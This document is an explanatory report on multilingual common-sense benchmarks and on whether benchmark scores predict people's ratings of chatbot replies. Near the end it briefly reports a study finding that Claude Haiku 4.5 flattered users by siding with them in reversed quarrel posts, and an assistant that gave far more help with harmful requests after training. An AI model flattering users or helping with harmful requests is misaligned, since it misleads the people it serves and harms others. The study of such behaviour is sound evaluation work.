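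Many researchers have compared languages with X-CSQA anyway. In 2023 Lai and colleagues gave ChatGPT 1,000 of its questions in each of the 16 languages, once with English instructions and once with machine-translated ones. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy in six of the languages.

| Language of the questions | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.0% | – |
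| French | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Polish | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| Chinese | 50.2% | 42.5% |
| Swahili | 35.6% | 46.6% |
| Urdu | 34.7% | 24.5% |

ChatGPT did better with English instructions on most of the paper's other tasks, but on this one it did better with translated instructions in 11 of the 15 other languages. Its Urdu score with translated instructions is barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and Urdu is 40 or 50 points behind English, depending on the instructions. Some of that gap may come from machine translation of the questions and instructions rather than from ChatGPT's common sense.

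### Human translation

For *XCOPA*, Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) had 600 COPA questions about causes and effects translated into 11 languages from 11 families, including Haitian Creole, Quechua, Tamil and Thai. They first tried crowd workers, whose translations were poor, and then hired one carefully selected translator per language. Each translator took between 12 and 20 hours.

Human translators can adapt a question that software would translate literally. Americans wrote the original COPA, which mentions bowling balls, parking meters and mortgages, things unfamiliar in some places. Ponti and colleagues told the translators to paraphrase these if possible, to substitute a similar concept if not, and to borrow the foreign word only as a last resort. "Faucet" became "pipe" in Tamil and Haitian Creole, while the Tamil translator spelled out "bowling ball" phonetically. A pipe isn't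 quite a faucet, though, and a borrowed word may leave a Tamil speaker reasoning about an object they have never seen.

Grammar can also change a question in translation. Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese verbs have no tense, so the Chinese version of "I wanted to conserve energy" could also mean "I want to conserve energy". Translators could have added words to make the time explicit, but Ponti and colleagues preferred sentences that sounded natural. Readers of these languages may therefore have to infer the order of events that English verbs indicate.

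Before translating a question, each translator chose an answer to the English version. Their choices agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 on the 500 test questions. Ponti and colleagues examined 16 of the other 100 questions, on which at least one translator had disagreed with the majority. Fourteen were ambiguous, such as one asking whether a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case would then finalise his theory or scrap it. Only two seemed to depend on culture. One of these asked whether a judge pounded the gavel because the courtroom broke into uproar or because the jury announced its verdict, which is hard to answer without knowing how American trials work.

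The translators' agreement may overstate how much people in very different places share the same common sense about causes. All 11 translators knew English well and answered in English, so they had probably absorbed much of the culture behind the questions. Someone who speaks only Quechua might disagree with the gold labels more often. Italian was the only language in which Ponti and colleagues had native speakers label a translated version, and the four people who did so agreed with one another about as closely as the translators had.

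Models soon improved on XCOPA. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat an earlier fine-tuned model by 14 points after seeing only four worked examples. But even high scores measure how well a model understands situations that Americans thought of. Translators can swap a faucet for a pipe, but they can't add the situations that a Quechua speaker would have written about.

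### One procedure in eight languages

Sakai and colleagues used the same procedure, rather than the same questions, in Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. As in CommonsenseQA, they started from groups of three related concepts in ConceptNet, which covers many languages. GPT-3.5 then wrote a question for each concept, reworded any that were awkward and added two more wrong answers.

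GPT-3.5 also checked the questions by trying to answer them. If it chose the gold answer, the question went into the test as "easy". If it didn't, two crowd workers decided whether the gold answer followed, and the question went in as "hard" only if both said it did. This cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $0.33 for the original CommonsenseQA.

The method can produce questions that can't be translated. One Japanese question about the elderly has the options *washi*, *watashi*, *boku*, *ore* and *uchi*. All five mean "I" or "me" and would be identical in English, but a Japanese speaker knows that *washi* suggests an old man.

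However, this saving means that no person checked the 1,071 easy questions among the 1,363 in the English test. If GPT-3.5 wrote a flawed question for a given answer and then chose that same answer, the flaw would have gone unnoticed.

The tests also differ in difficulty, even though the same steps were used in each language. Hard questions make up 46% of the Russian test but only 18% of the German one. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at answering or writing Russian questions, or the Russian part of ConceptNet may have been poorer source material. A model's overall scores in Russian and German therefore come from different mixtures of hard and easier questions. Comparing only the hard questions would help, but what counts as hard depends on what one model got wrong in each language.

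### Global PIQA's two test sets

*Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to have native speakers write the questions themselves. It extends the idea of PIQA, the English test about everyday objects. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries built it, most of them language researchers who worked for co-authorship rather than pay. The team asked for questions that an average native speaker could probably answer, and encouraged contributors to write about local foods, objects and customs.

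Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences that its members' family and friends had said, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to see whether they sounded realistic. Sixteen groups started from drafts by language models and had to throw most of them away. The two that kept count used 15% and 22% of the drafts.

This separately written set has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 language varieties. A variety can be a dialect or the same language in a different script. About 60% of the questions involve something specific to a culture.

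A model that fails a Yoruba question about a Yoruba dish on this set may not know the dish, or may not understand Yoruba well enough to follow the question. To tell which, Chang and colleagues built a parallel set. Two English speakers wrote 109 questions meant to depend on no particular culture, Google's Gemini models translated them into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. A model that does well on the parallel questions in Yoruba can evidently read the language, so its failures on the other set are more likely to come from gaps in cultural knowledge, which the parallel set is not meant to test.

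Writing questions that don't depend on culture was difficult. One was about whether sugar melts or dissolves, but at least 25 of the language varieties use one verb for both. The team dropped it and five others from every language, leaving 103. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west, so its version has two fewer questions. Urhobo, also from Nigeria, has words for only three colours (red, white and black), so the translator had to borrow "blue" and "yellow".

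The corrections also show the risk of unchecked machine translation. Native speakers changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, both Nigerian languages. Those versions must have needed almost complete rewriting, even though the team used far better translation software than existed when Lin and colleagues made X-CSQA.

### Results on Global PIQA

Some closed models averaged over 90% on both sets. The closed models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Google's Gemma 4 31B. On the parallel set, it scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in Sub-Saharan African languages.

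Gemma probably did worse on the separately written local questions than on the parallel ones, although its raw score over all languages was higher, at 84.9% compared with 82.4%. The parallel questions have four options and the others two, so guessing would get 25% right on the parallel set and 50% on the other. Corrected for guessing, the scores become 77% on the parallel set and 70% on the separately written one. The same correction widens the gap between Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa from 28 points to 37.

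The next table gives the best score any model reached in each of six languages, with the corrected score in brackets. Chang and colleagues report the uncorrected scores.

| Language | Parallel set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (100%) | 96% (92%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |
| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Urhobo | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Isoko | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
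| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |

The best models could clearly read Plateau Malagasy and Lingala, which is spoken mainly in the two Congos, but they had trouble with the local questions in both languages. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker cultural knowledge. The models seem to have barely understood the parallel questions in Idoma.

Isoko, another Nigerian language, doesn't fit this explanation. No model got more than 60% of its parallel questions right, yet one got 96% of the separately written ones. A model that struggles to read about sugar and colours in Isoko could hardly know its speakers' everyday life that well. The Isoko contributors may have written easier questions, or the wrong answers may have been easy to spot, as in the original PIQA. Other contributors may have written unusually hard questions, which could account for part of the drop in Lingala.

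### How much 100 questions can show

A score of 72 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 63% to 80%. For 92% on 103 questions, the range is about 85% to 96%. These ranges don't overlap, so the drop in Lingala is too large to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of more than a hundred such comparisons. Both scores may be a little too high, because the best score among many models is likely to include some good luck.

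Most differences between languages are much smaller. On the separately written set, the best score in most varieties is between 90% and 100%, and two languages with scores near 95% must differ by about six points for the difference to be statistically significant. The order of the languages within that range is therefore largely noise. Comparisons on the parallel set are somewhat more precise, because every language has the same questions and a difficult one tends to lower all the scores together.

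Thousands of questions per language would reduce the noise, but a ranking on the separately written set still wouldn't mean much, because the contributors chose their own topics and level of difficulty. By the team's count, 100% of the Yoruba and Egyptian Arabic questions are specific to a culture, compared with 13% of the English ones and 5% of the Serbian ones. These percentages are rough, since one native English speaker did most of the classifying from English translations. The best score is 100% in Tunisian Arabic and 96% in English, but this doesn't show that models have more common sense in Tunisian Arabic. Chang and colleagues warn that difficulty varies substantially between languages on this set.

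Developers can still compare models within a language, because the models all answer the same 100 questions. Developers could also follow one language over time to see whether new models are learning more about its speakers' daily life.

### Weak language skills or missing knowledge

Writing an answer takes more command of a language than picking one. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called MULTICOM, in which a model has to write a sensible sentence containing three given words. Given "dog", "ball" and "park", a model could write "the dog chased the ball across the park", but "the ball walked the dog to the park" would be grammatical and absurd.

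The researchers used software to translate a Spanish dataset into English and Valencian, a variety of Catalan. They made the Dutch version from the English one, so it had been translated twice. Most of the small open models they tested did best in English, even though the Spanish text was the original, which suggests that translation errors were not the main reason for low scores. The words are ordinary in all four languages, so the most likely explanation is that these models write English better than the other three.

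The scoring may have exaggerated the difference, however. The automatic measures relied on tools that developers usually build and test mainly on English, and the two language models used as judges were instructed in English. People also preferred the English sentences, but they rated only 20 per language, all from a single three-billion-parameter model. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues couldn't find Valencian speakers on the platform they used, so Catalan speakers rated the Valencian sentences. EuroLLM and Salamandra, which were deliberately trained on many languages, were less obviously better in English. This suggests that the imbalance comes from the training data.

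*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model lacks the knowledge or only the language. Native speakers wrote 1,055 difficult questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. In one, someone wants to be in Cancún for Candlemas, a holiday on 2 February, with two full weekends for the beach, and asks which days to fly. The team also produced English versions of the 580 questions about culture or culturally specific maths but kept the foreign setting, so a model still had to know when Candlemas is.

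If a model fails in Spanish but succeeds in English, it has the knowledge but failed because of the Spanish. If it fails in both, it may lack the knowledge or may have miscounted the days. The table shows how many points the average accuracy of 14 models changed when they answered in English.

| Original language | Questions about culture | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| French | −5.0 | +1.0 |
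| Spanish | +3.5 | +19.1 |
| Chinese | +1.4 | +12.5 |

English helped considerably with the Spanish and Chinese maths questions but hardly at all with the cultural ones, and it made results on French culture slightly worse. After looking at individual answers, Fabbri and colleagues concluded that models recalled the background facts for the maths questions more reliably in English. They think the facts behind the cultural questions were so specific that the models often hadn't learned them in any language, a problem that better translation wouldn't fix.

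The selection of questions probably inflates the gains. The test includes only questions that at least three of five leading models had failed in the original language. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the models would have done somewhat better on a second attempt in any language. This applies to both kinds of question, though, so it doesn't easily explain why maths gained so much more. The selection also accounts for much of the test's difficulty. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored only 49%, but that score is a poor guide to how often it would fail on a Spanish speaker's ordinary questions.

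Fabbri and colleagues left out wordplay because the puns don't work in English. In one French dialogue, the reader has to notice that *marre tôt* ("fed up early") sounds like *marteau* ("hammer"). A test translated from English would contain nothing like this, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot gets the joke.

### Common sense or local knowledge?

Some of these questions have little to do with common sense. One MultiNRC problem requires the year of the sixth Cannes Film Festival, which many French adults would have to look up. Lai and colleagues counted a set of fill-in questions from Wikipedia in Indian languages as common-sense reasoning, but their Hindi example is a geography question about which state contains the Sirohi district. A reader could answer it without knowing where Sirohi is, because Rajasthan is the only place among the four options.

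The harder cases are facts that everyone in one place knows but people elsewhere don't. Lin and colleagues regard most common-sense facts as the same in every language and tried to remove the others, so X-CSQA avoids questions about weddings. Chang and colleagues define common sense as what most people in a community know, so a question about the usual time for a wedding belongs in the test even if the answer differs between countries.

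The second definition is better for judging a chatbot, because speakers take local customs for granted just as they do physical facts. Someone who says "I'll call you after the wedding" may mean mid-afternoon in one country and past midnight in another, and wouldn't think to explain which. A chatbot that assumed the wrong custom would misunderstand the message, as would one that didn't know how long weddings last.

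The definition needs a limit, or anything known to some group of enthusiasts would count. What an average native speaker would know is a reasonable limit, though some cases remain doubtful. Global PIQA removed obscure historical facts where possible, but kept a few in languages that would otherwise have had too few questions. It also kept questions about the locations of cities and famous monuments, which are close to ordinary geography.

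A bigger difficulty is that people who share a language don't always share customs. Global PIQA has separate sets for the Spanish of Mexico, Peru and Spain, but a chatbot that receives a message in Spanish may not know which country it came from. If a test asks what people drink in the morning without naming a place, a chatbot can lose points for an answer that is right in Peru but wrong in Spain. The most sensible reply might be that it depends, but a multiple-choice test would score that as wrong. Test makers can avoid both problems by naming the place in the question.

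## Whether the scores predict good conversation

Researchers can check whether a benchmark predicts good conversation by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same chatbots' replies. If the chatbots that do best on HellaSwag also write the replies people like best, a cheap multiple-choice test could replace some of the expensive ratings. Researchers have made this comparison several times for common-sense tests, but the main studies below left out sentiment analysis, so there is much less evidence about that skill.

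### Four sizes of Llama 2

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. People saw a Llama conversation next to one with GPT-3.5 and rated which they preferred on a seven-point scale. They judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. In total, 2,104 people took part, and at least three rated each pair.

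The researchers sorted the ratings into 55 kinds of request, such as advice about relationships, and gave each model 160 benchmark scores. Many of these scores come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, because the researchers counted each of its subjects separately. They calculated how each score correlated with the ratings for each kind of request.

Most of the correlations were strongly positive. HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA had some of the highest average correlations, while COPA and SIQA (a multiple-choice test about people's intentions and reactions) had weak ones. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest replies. Ratings for help with language were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. One such request was to make "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier, which requires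 judging tone.

The study's appendix lists no test of labelling text as positive, negative or neutral. The closest tests are ETHOS, which measures whether a model can detect hate speech, and "snarks", in which the model picks the sarcastic sentence from two. ETHOS had one of the weakest correlations with human ratings. The study therefore provides no evidence that sentiment scores predict good conversation.

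### Why four models are too few

The four models differ mainly in size, and larger models of the same family do better at almost everything, so size alone would probably have correlated with the human ratings. Any two abilities that improve with size will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

Scores and ratings of only four models can also agree by chance. The models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a score and an unrelated rating will produce the same order one time in 24. Comparing 160 scores with 55 kinds of rating gives 8,800 pairs, and about 370 of them would match perfectly by chance. With four models, a single Pearson correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

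Schaeffer and colleagues found three independent patterns in the table of correlations and interpreted them as underlying dimensions, including a general ability and a separate one for safety. But a Pearson correlation uses only the difference between each model's score and the average of the four, and these differences add up to zero. Any three of them determine the fourth, so four models can give at most three patterns, whatever their abilities. The same limit applies to Spearman correlations, which use ranks. Kendall correlations avoid it by comparing the models in pairs, and they gave four patterns.

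The weak result for SIQA is equally hard to interpret. Knowing how people react probably helps in conversation, but if the four models had similar SIQA scores, small random differences would have determined the correlation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but three models are very few for fitting a formula with about 150 inputs, and they warn against reading too much into the result.

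### Studies with more models

Later studies often take their human ratings from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where people enter a prompt, compare two anonymous replies and vote. The votes give each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. The probability that people prefer model *a* to model *b* is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)),

where *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the two ratings. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, rated 1,224, and a version of GPT-4 rated 1,314. On those ratings, people should prefer GPT-4 about 63% of the time.

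*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Elo rankings of 30 models with their scores on eight benchmarks. The table shows the Spearman correlations for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
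| MGSM (maths problems) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| XQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

This is much better evidence than a comparison of four sizes of one model. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) also reports strong correlations between Elo ratings and translated HellaSwag scores, using 17 models. But scores on school science and maths tests predict people's preferences about as well as HellaSwag scores do, so the correlation may come from general ability rather than common sense. Models can also often pick the right HellaSwag ending without seeing the question, a known flaw that adds to the doubt. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), the task that matched Elo rankings best, with a correlation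 of about 0.97 over 13 models, was HotpotQA, which involves combining facts from Wikipedia articles and is hardly a test of conversation.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, removed the effect of model size by having ten AI agents each turn the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. People then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. Progress on 12 benchmarks correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, though with only ten models the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The assistant with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition came eighth with human voters.

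The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve the assistants. Eight of the ten closed some of the gap to NVIDIA's own version of the model, after adjustment for answer length and formatting. Changes in their benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in their ratings (a correlation of −0.19). Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a developer relying on the benchmarks would have missed most of this improvement. None of the 20 benchmarks in the study specifically tests sentiment or everyday common sense.

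### Common-sense scores and related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether common-sense scores predict anything that general ability doesn't. They tested 23 open models from six families on HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and Winogrande, and on eight tasks that require similar reasoning in a richer context. These included recognising indirect requests, working out what a character wrongly believes, and following physical changes through a story. The eight tasks are closer than the four benchmarks to what a listener has to do, but they are still tests, so the study doesn't show whether people enjoy talking to the models.

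The common-sense scores predicted results well on only two tasks, those on false beliefs and physical changes. On conversational implicature, Grice's term for implied meaning, several correlations were negative. A model's rank on a common-sense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. Unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks were a poor way to choose a model for these tasks.

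Gevers and Daelemans then adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense. None of the correlations remained statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure only general ability, because 23 models are few for so many adjustments. Adding the common-sense scores improved predictions for model families left out of the calculation, again mainly on false beliefs and physical changes. Predictions remained poor for sarcasm and for CEI, a test of emotional and social inference. Once unclear items were removed, CEI had only 31 questions, too few to measure any model precisely.

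Chizhov and colleagues reduced HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items to about 1,500 better ones, a set called GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag ranked the models much as HellaSwag did and showed no reliable sign of predicting the eight tasks better than HellaSwag did.

### Translated and local tests

The human ratings are also relevant to whether researchers should translate a test or write a new one in each language. Wu and colleagues reviewed 2,024 studies containing multilingual benchmarks, published from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 61.4% used untranslated material and 13.2% used human translators. Assuming ten cents per item, they estimate that the benchmarks cost over $11 million in total.

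The study's best-known conclusion, that local tests match people's judgement better than translated ones, rests on one comparison in Chinese. CMMLU, a set of questions from real Chinese exams, correlated with Elo rankings at 0.68, against 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for a version by human translators. With 30 models, the margins of error are wide, roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine translation. CMMLU also has different questions from MMLU, so its advantage may not come from being written locally. In all four languages in the table, translated HellaSwag correlated with Elo rankings at least as strongly as CMMLU did in Chinese.

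Two studies of smaller languages further support the idea. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models in Basque and found that average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with Basque speakers' preferences at over 0.80. The link was clearest for tests people wrote in Basque. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations with human ratings of 0.86 for Estonian exams and 0.80 for word definitions. Those ratings came from only 47 questions, which were translated from English.

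By contrast, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a negative correlation between Elo ratings and scores on INCLUDE, which uses exam questions collected in many countries. Models' INCLUDE scores correlated almost perfectly with their scores on a hard English exam benchmark. The languages tested may explain why the results differ. Models still vary greatly in how well they write Basque, so any sound test in Basque will detect a difference that speakers notice. Leading models all write good French and German, so an exam in those languages mostly measures knowledge and reasoning.

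Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, point out that earlier comparisons, including Wu and colleagues', did not account for strong models doing well on any benchmark. They tested 29 models on translated MMLU and on local tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. After they adjusted for model size and reading ability in the language, the translated scores still helped to predict the local ones in four of seven comparisons. The translated scores were most useful for predicting results on Swedish university entrance and professional exams, which share subjects with MMLU. They did not significantly help to predict results on a test of facts about Swedish people and events, but that test also required written answers, which may have contributed to the result.

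The same may be true of common-sense tests such as Global PIQA, but the local tests in these studies were mostly exams and trivia, so the results don't show whether it is.

### Sense, specificity and emotional skill

Some tests come closer to conversation by judging replies the chatbot writes. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), people answered two yes-or-no questions about each reply from Google's chatbot Meena: whether it made sense in the conversation, and whether it was specific to that conversation. The second question is necessary because a reply such as "I don't know" makes sense after "Do you like spicy food?" but would also fit thousands of other questions.

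Chatbots that made more sense also seemed more human. Sensibleness accounted for 99% of the variation in human likeness between systems, and specificity for 89%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the ratings predict human likeness, because one point on each graph was a real person, far above most of the chatbots, and an extreme point makes a straight line fit better. Neither rating measures sentiment, so an unkind reply can score well on both. For example, "Then you will miss the wedding" would be a sensible and specific reply to the user whose flight was cancelled.

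*EQ-Bench* (2023) tests emotional understanding more directly than a polarity label does. A model reads a dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. The paper lists EQ-Bench and HellaSwag scores for eight models.

| Model | EQ-Bench | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 51.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 43.8 | 84.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.8 | 84.0 |
| Vicuna 33B | 36.5 | 83.0 |
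| Vicuna 13B | 32.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 81.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.4 | 78.6 |

The two rankings are nearly identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, which makes it harder to treat emotional understanding and everyday plausibility as separate skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the usual requirement that tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). The scores of these eight models show little sign of discriminant validity. All of the models are from 2023, and a group of current models of similar strength might show more of a difference.

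Preference votes are not a good substitute for a test of emotional skill either. Votes on code, essays and trivia mostly reflect something other than how a chatbot treats someone who is upset. *Language Model Council* (2024) had people compare nine models' answers in a task about emotional intelligence. The resulting ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's at only 0.48, or 0.52 when Arena's ranking was limited to prompts related to emotions. With nine models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. When a panel of language models judged the same task, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.92.

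Responding well to feelings can also mean disagreeing. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a second version that reverses who was at fault. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is flattering the writer, even if each reply sounds warm and sensible. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 points more often in its chat interface than when the researchers queried it directly through a program.

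Even this test covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether someone who talks to a chatbot every night comes to rely on it in place of friends. A vote for the nicer of two replies can't show this either, and might reward the chatbot that encourages that reliance. Researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months to detect that kind of harm.

### What people ask chatbots for

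Chat logs roughly show how often the two skills matter. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 requests in each of six languages from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and had a language model sort them into categories. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in every language. Common-sense reasoning and programming were among the top three categories in almost all of the languages, and maths accounted for 3% to 7% of requests. The researchers caution that people mostly use these two sources for research, so the requests may not represent the general public.

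The category of common-sense reasoning is vague, so its high position may not justify the second test. The researchers supplied five categories (greetings, writing, translation, maths and programming) and let the model invent others. The model may have put many ordinary questions that mainly needed facts under common sense. The researchers also left greetings out of the results because a greeting isn't a task, although small talk is a large part of human conversation. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, describes users' requests as mostly common questions and chit-chat. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model for programming, did worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

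Sorting requests by topic can't show how many conversations depend on reading the user's mood or on common sense. The remark about the flight and the wedding would count as a travel question, though a good reply requires both. A request to soften a complaint to a neighbour would count as writing. Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of whole conversations and judging, for each one, whether misreading the user's mood or missing an unstated fact would have led to a worse reply. They would probably find that common sense matters in a large share of conversations, and mood in a smaller share where mistakes are more hurtful.

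### Cheap tests and whole conversations

The best argument for the two tests is that anyone can repeat them. Every model gets the same items, the gold labels don't change, and a developer can run the tests after each day of training. Human ratings are slow, and voters respond to things other than quality. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. In the second round, the assistant that gained most had increased its median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. The researchers adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, but such an adjustment can't be used to distinguish padding from useful detail.

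Voters also disagree with each other. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and others, who calculated a separate ranking of models for each of 115 Arena voters. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04. Another method of calculating the individual rankings gave 0.43, so some of the disagreement comes from the method. Still, a chatbot that wins the overall vote may not suit a particular user.

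The argument for judging whole conversations is that short tests leave out too much, including memory, clarifying questions and the wording of the reply. In Kim and colleagues' study of Alexa Prize conversations, users' sentiment was only weakly related to their ratings, which is a reason to look at more than mood. Benchmark scores also may not describe the product people use. Wang and colleagues sent the same items to seven systems through their chat interfaces and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, and scores were 3.4 points lower on average in the chat interfaces.

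The gap was much larger in some cases. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on Winogrande in ChatGPT than through the programming interface, though its HellaSwag score hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored five points higher on Winogrande than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the programming interface, but slightly lower in the chat interface. The researchers couldn't confirm that each company ran exactly the same model in both places. The published score doesn't apply to what chat users get, whether the company changed the model or the software around it.

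Having a language model judge written replies is a compromise between the two approaches. WildBench works this way, and of the benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' study, it came closest to human ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. The judge needs checking, though, because *UXBench* reports that models tend to give higher scores to replies from their own family. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) suggests another compromise for voice assistants, which is to use human satisfaction ratings to learn how much weight to give each benchmark item. A test maker could do the same with common-sense questions, drop those that don't help predict satisfaction, and repeat the process as models change.

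A chatbot can also get worse in ways that its improved ratings don't show. After its second round of training, one of Huang and colleagues' assistants gave far more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Developers therefore need some fixed tests even when their main goal is to satisfy people's preferences.

### The evidence a test maker owes

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, even though the reviewers accepted loose evidence, such as makers' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare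 results.

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro did better than most on statistics, since they tested whether the differences between languages could be due to chance. Their choice of data was weaker. They filtered a website for datasets in the right languages, which is a clear case of convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easy to get. Bean and colleagues warn against this practice, and 27.0% of the benchmarks relied on it at least partly.

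The review recommends starting from a precise definition that states what the test leaves out, and measuring each component separately. For common sense, that means checking whether a model knows the relevant facts before blaming its reasoning. Makers should also examine the mistakes. If most errors on a sentiment test come from tweets on the border between neutral and mildly negative, a higher score won't help a user in distress. Improvement would be worthwhile if the errors come from missed sarcasm or bad news stated flatly.

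Test makers need one more comparison to support a claim about conversation. For a sentiment test, they could collect conversations in which the user's mood changes what a good reply would be, and have people rate several dozen models' replies. They could then check whether, among models of similar general ability, tweet-labelling scores predict those ratings better than school science scores do. For a common-sense test, they could do the same with conversations that depend on an unstated fact.
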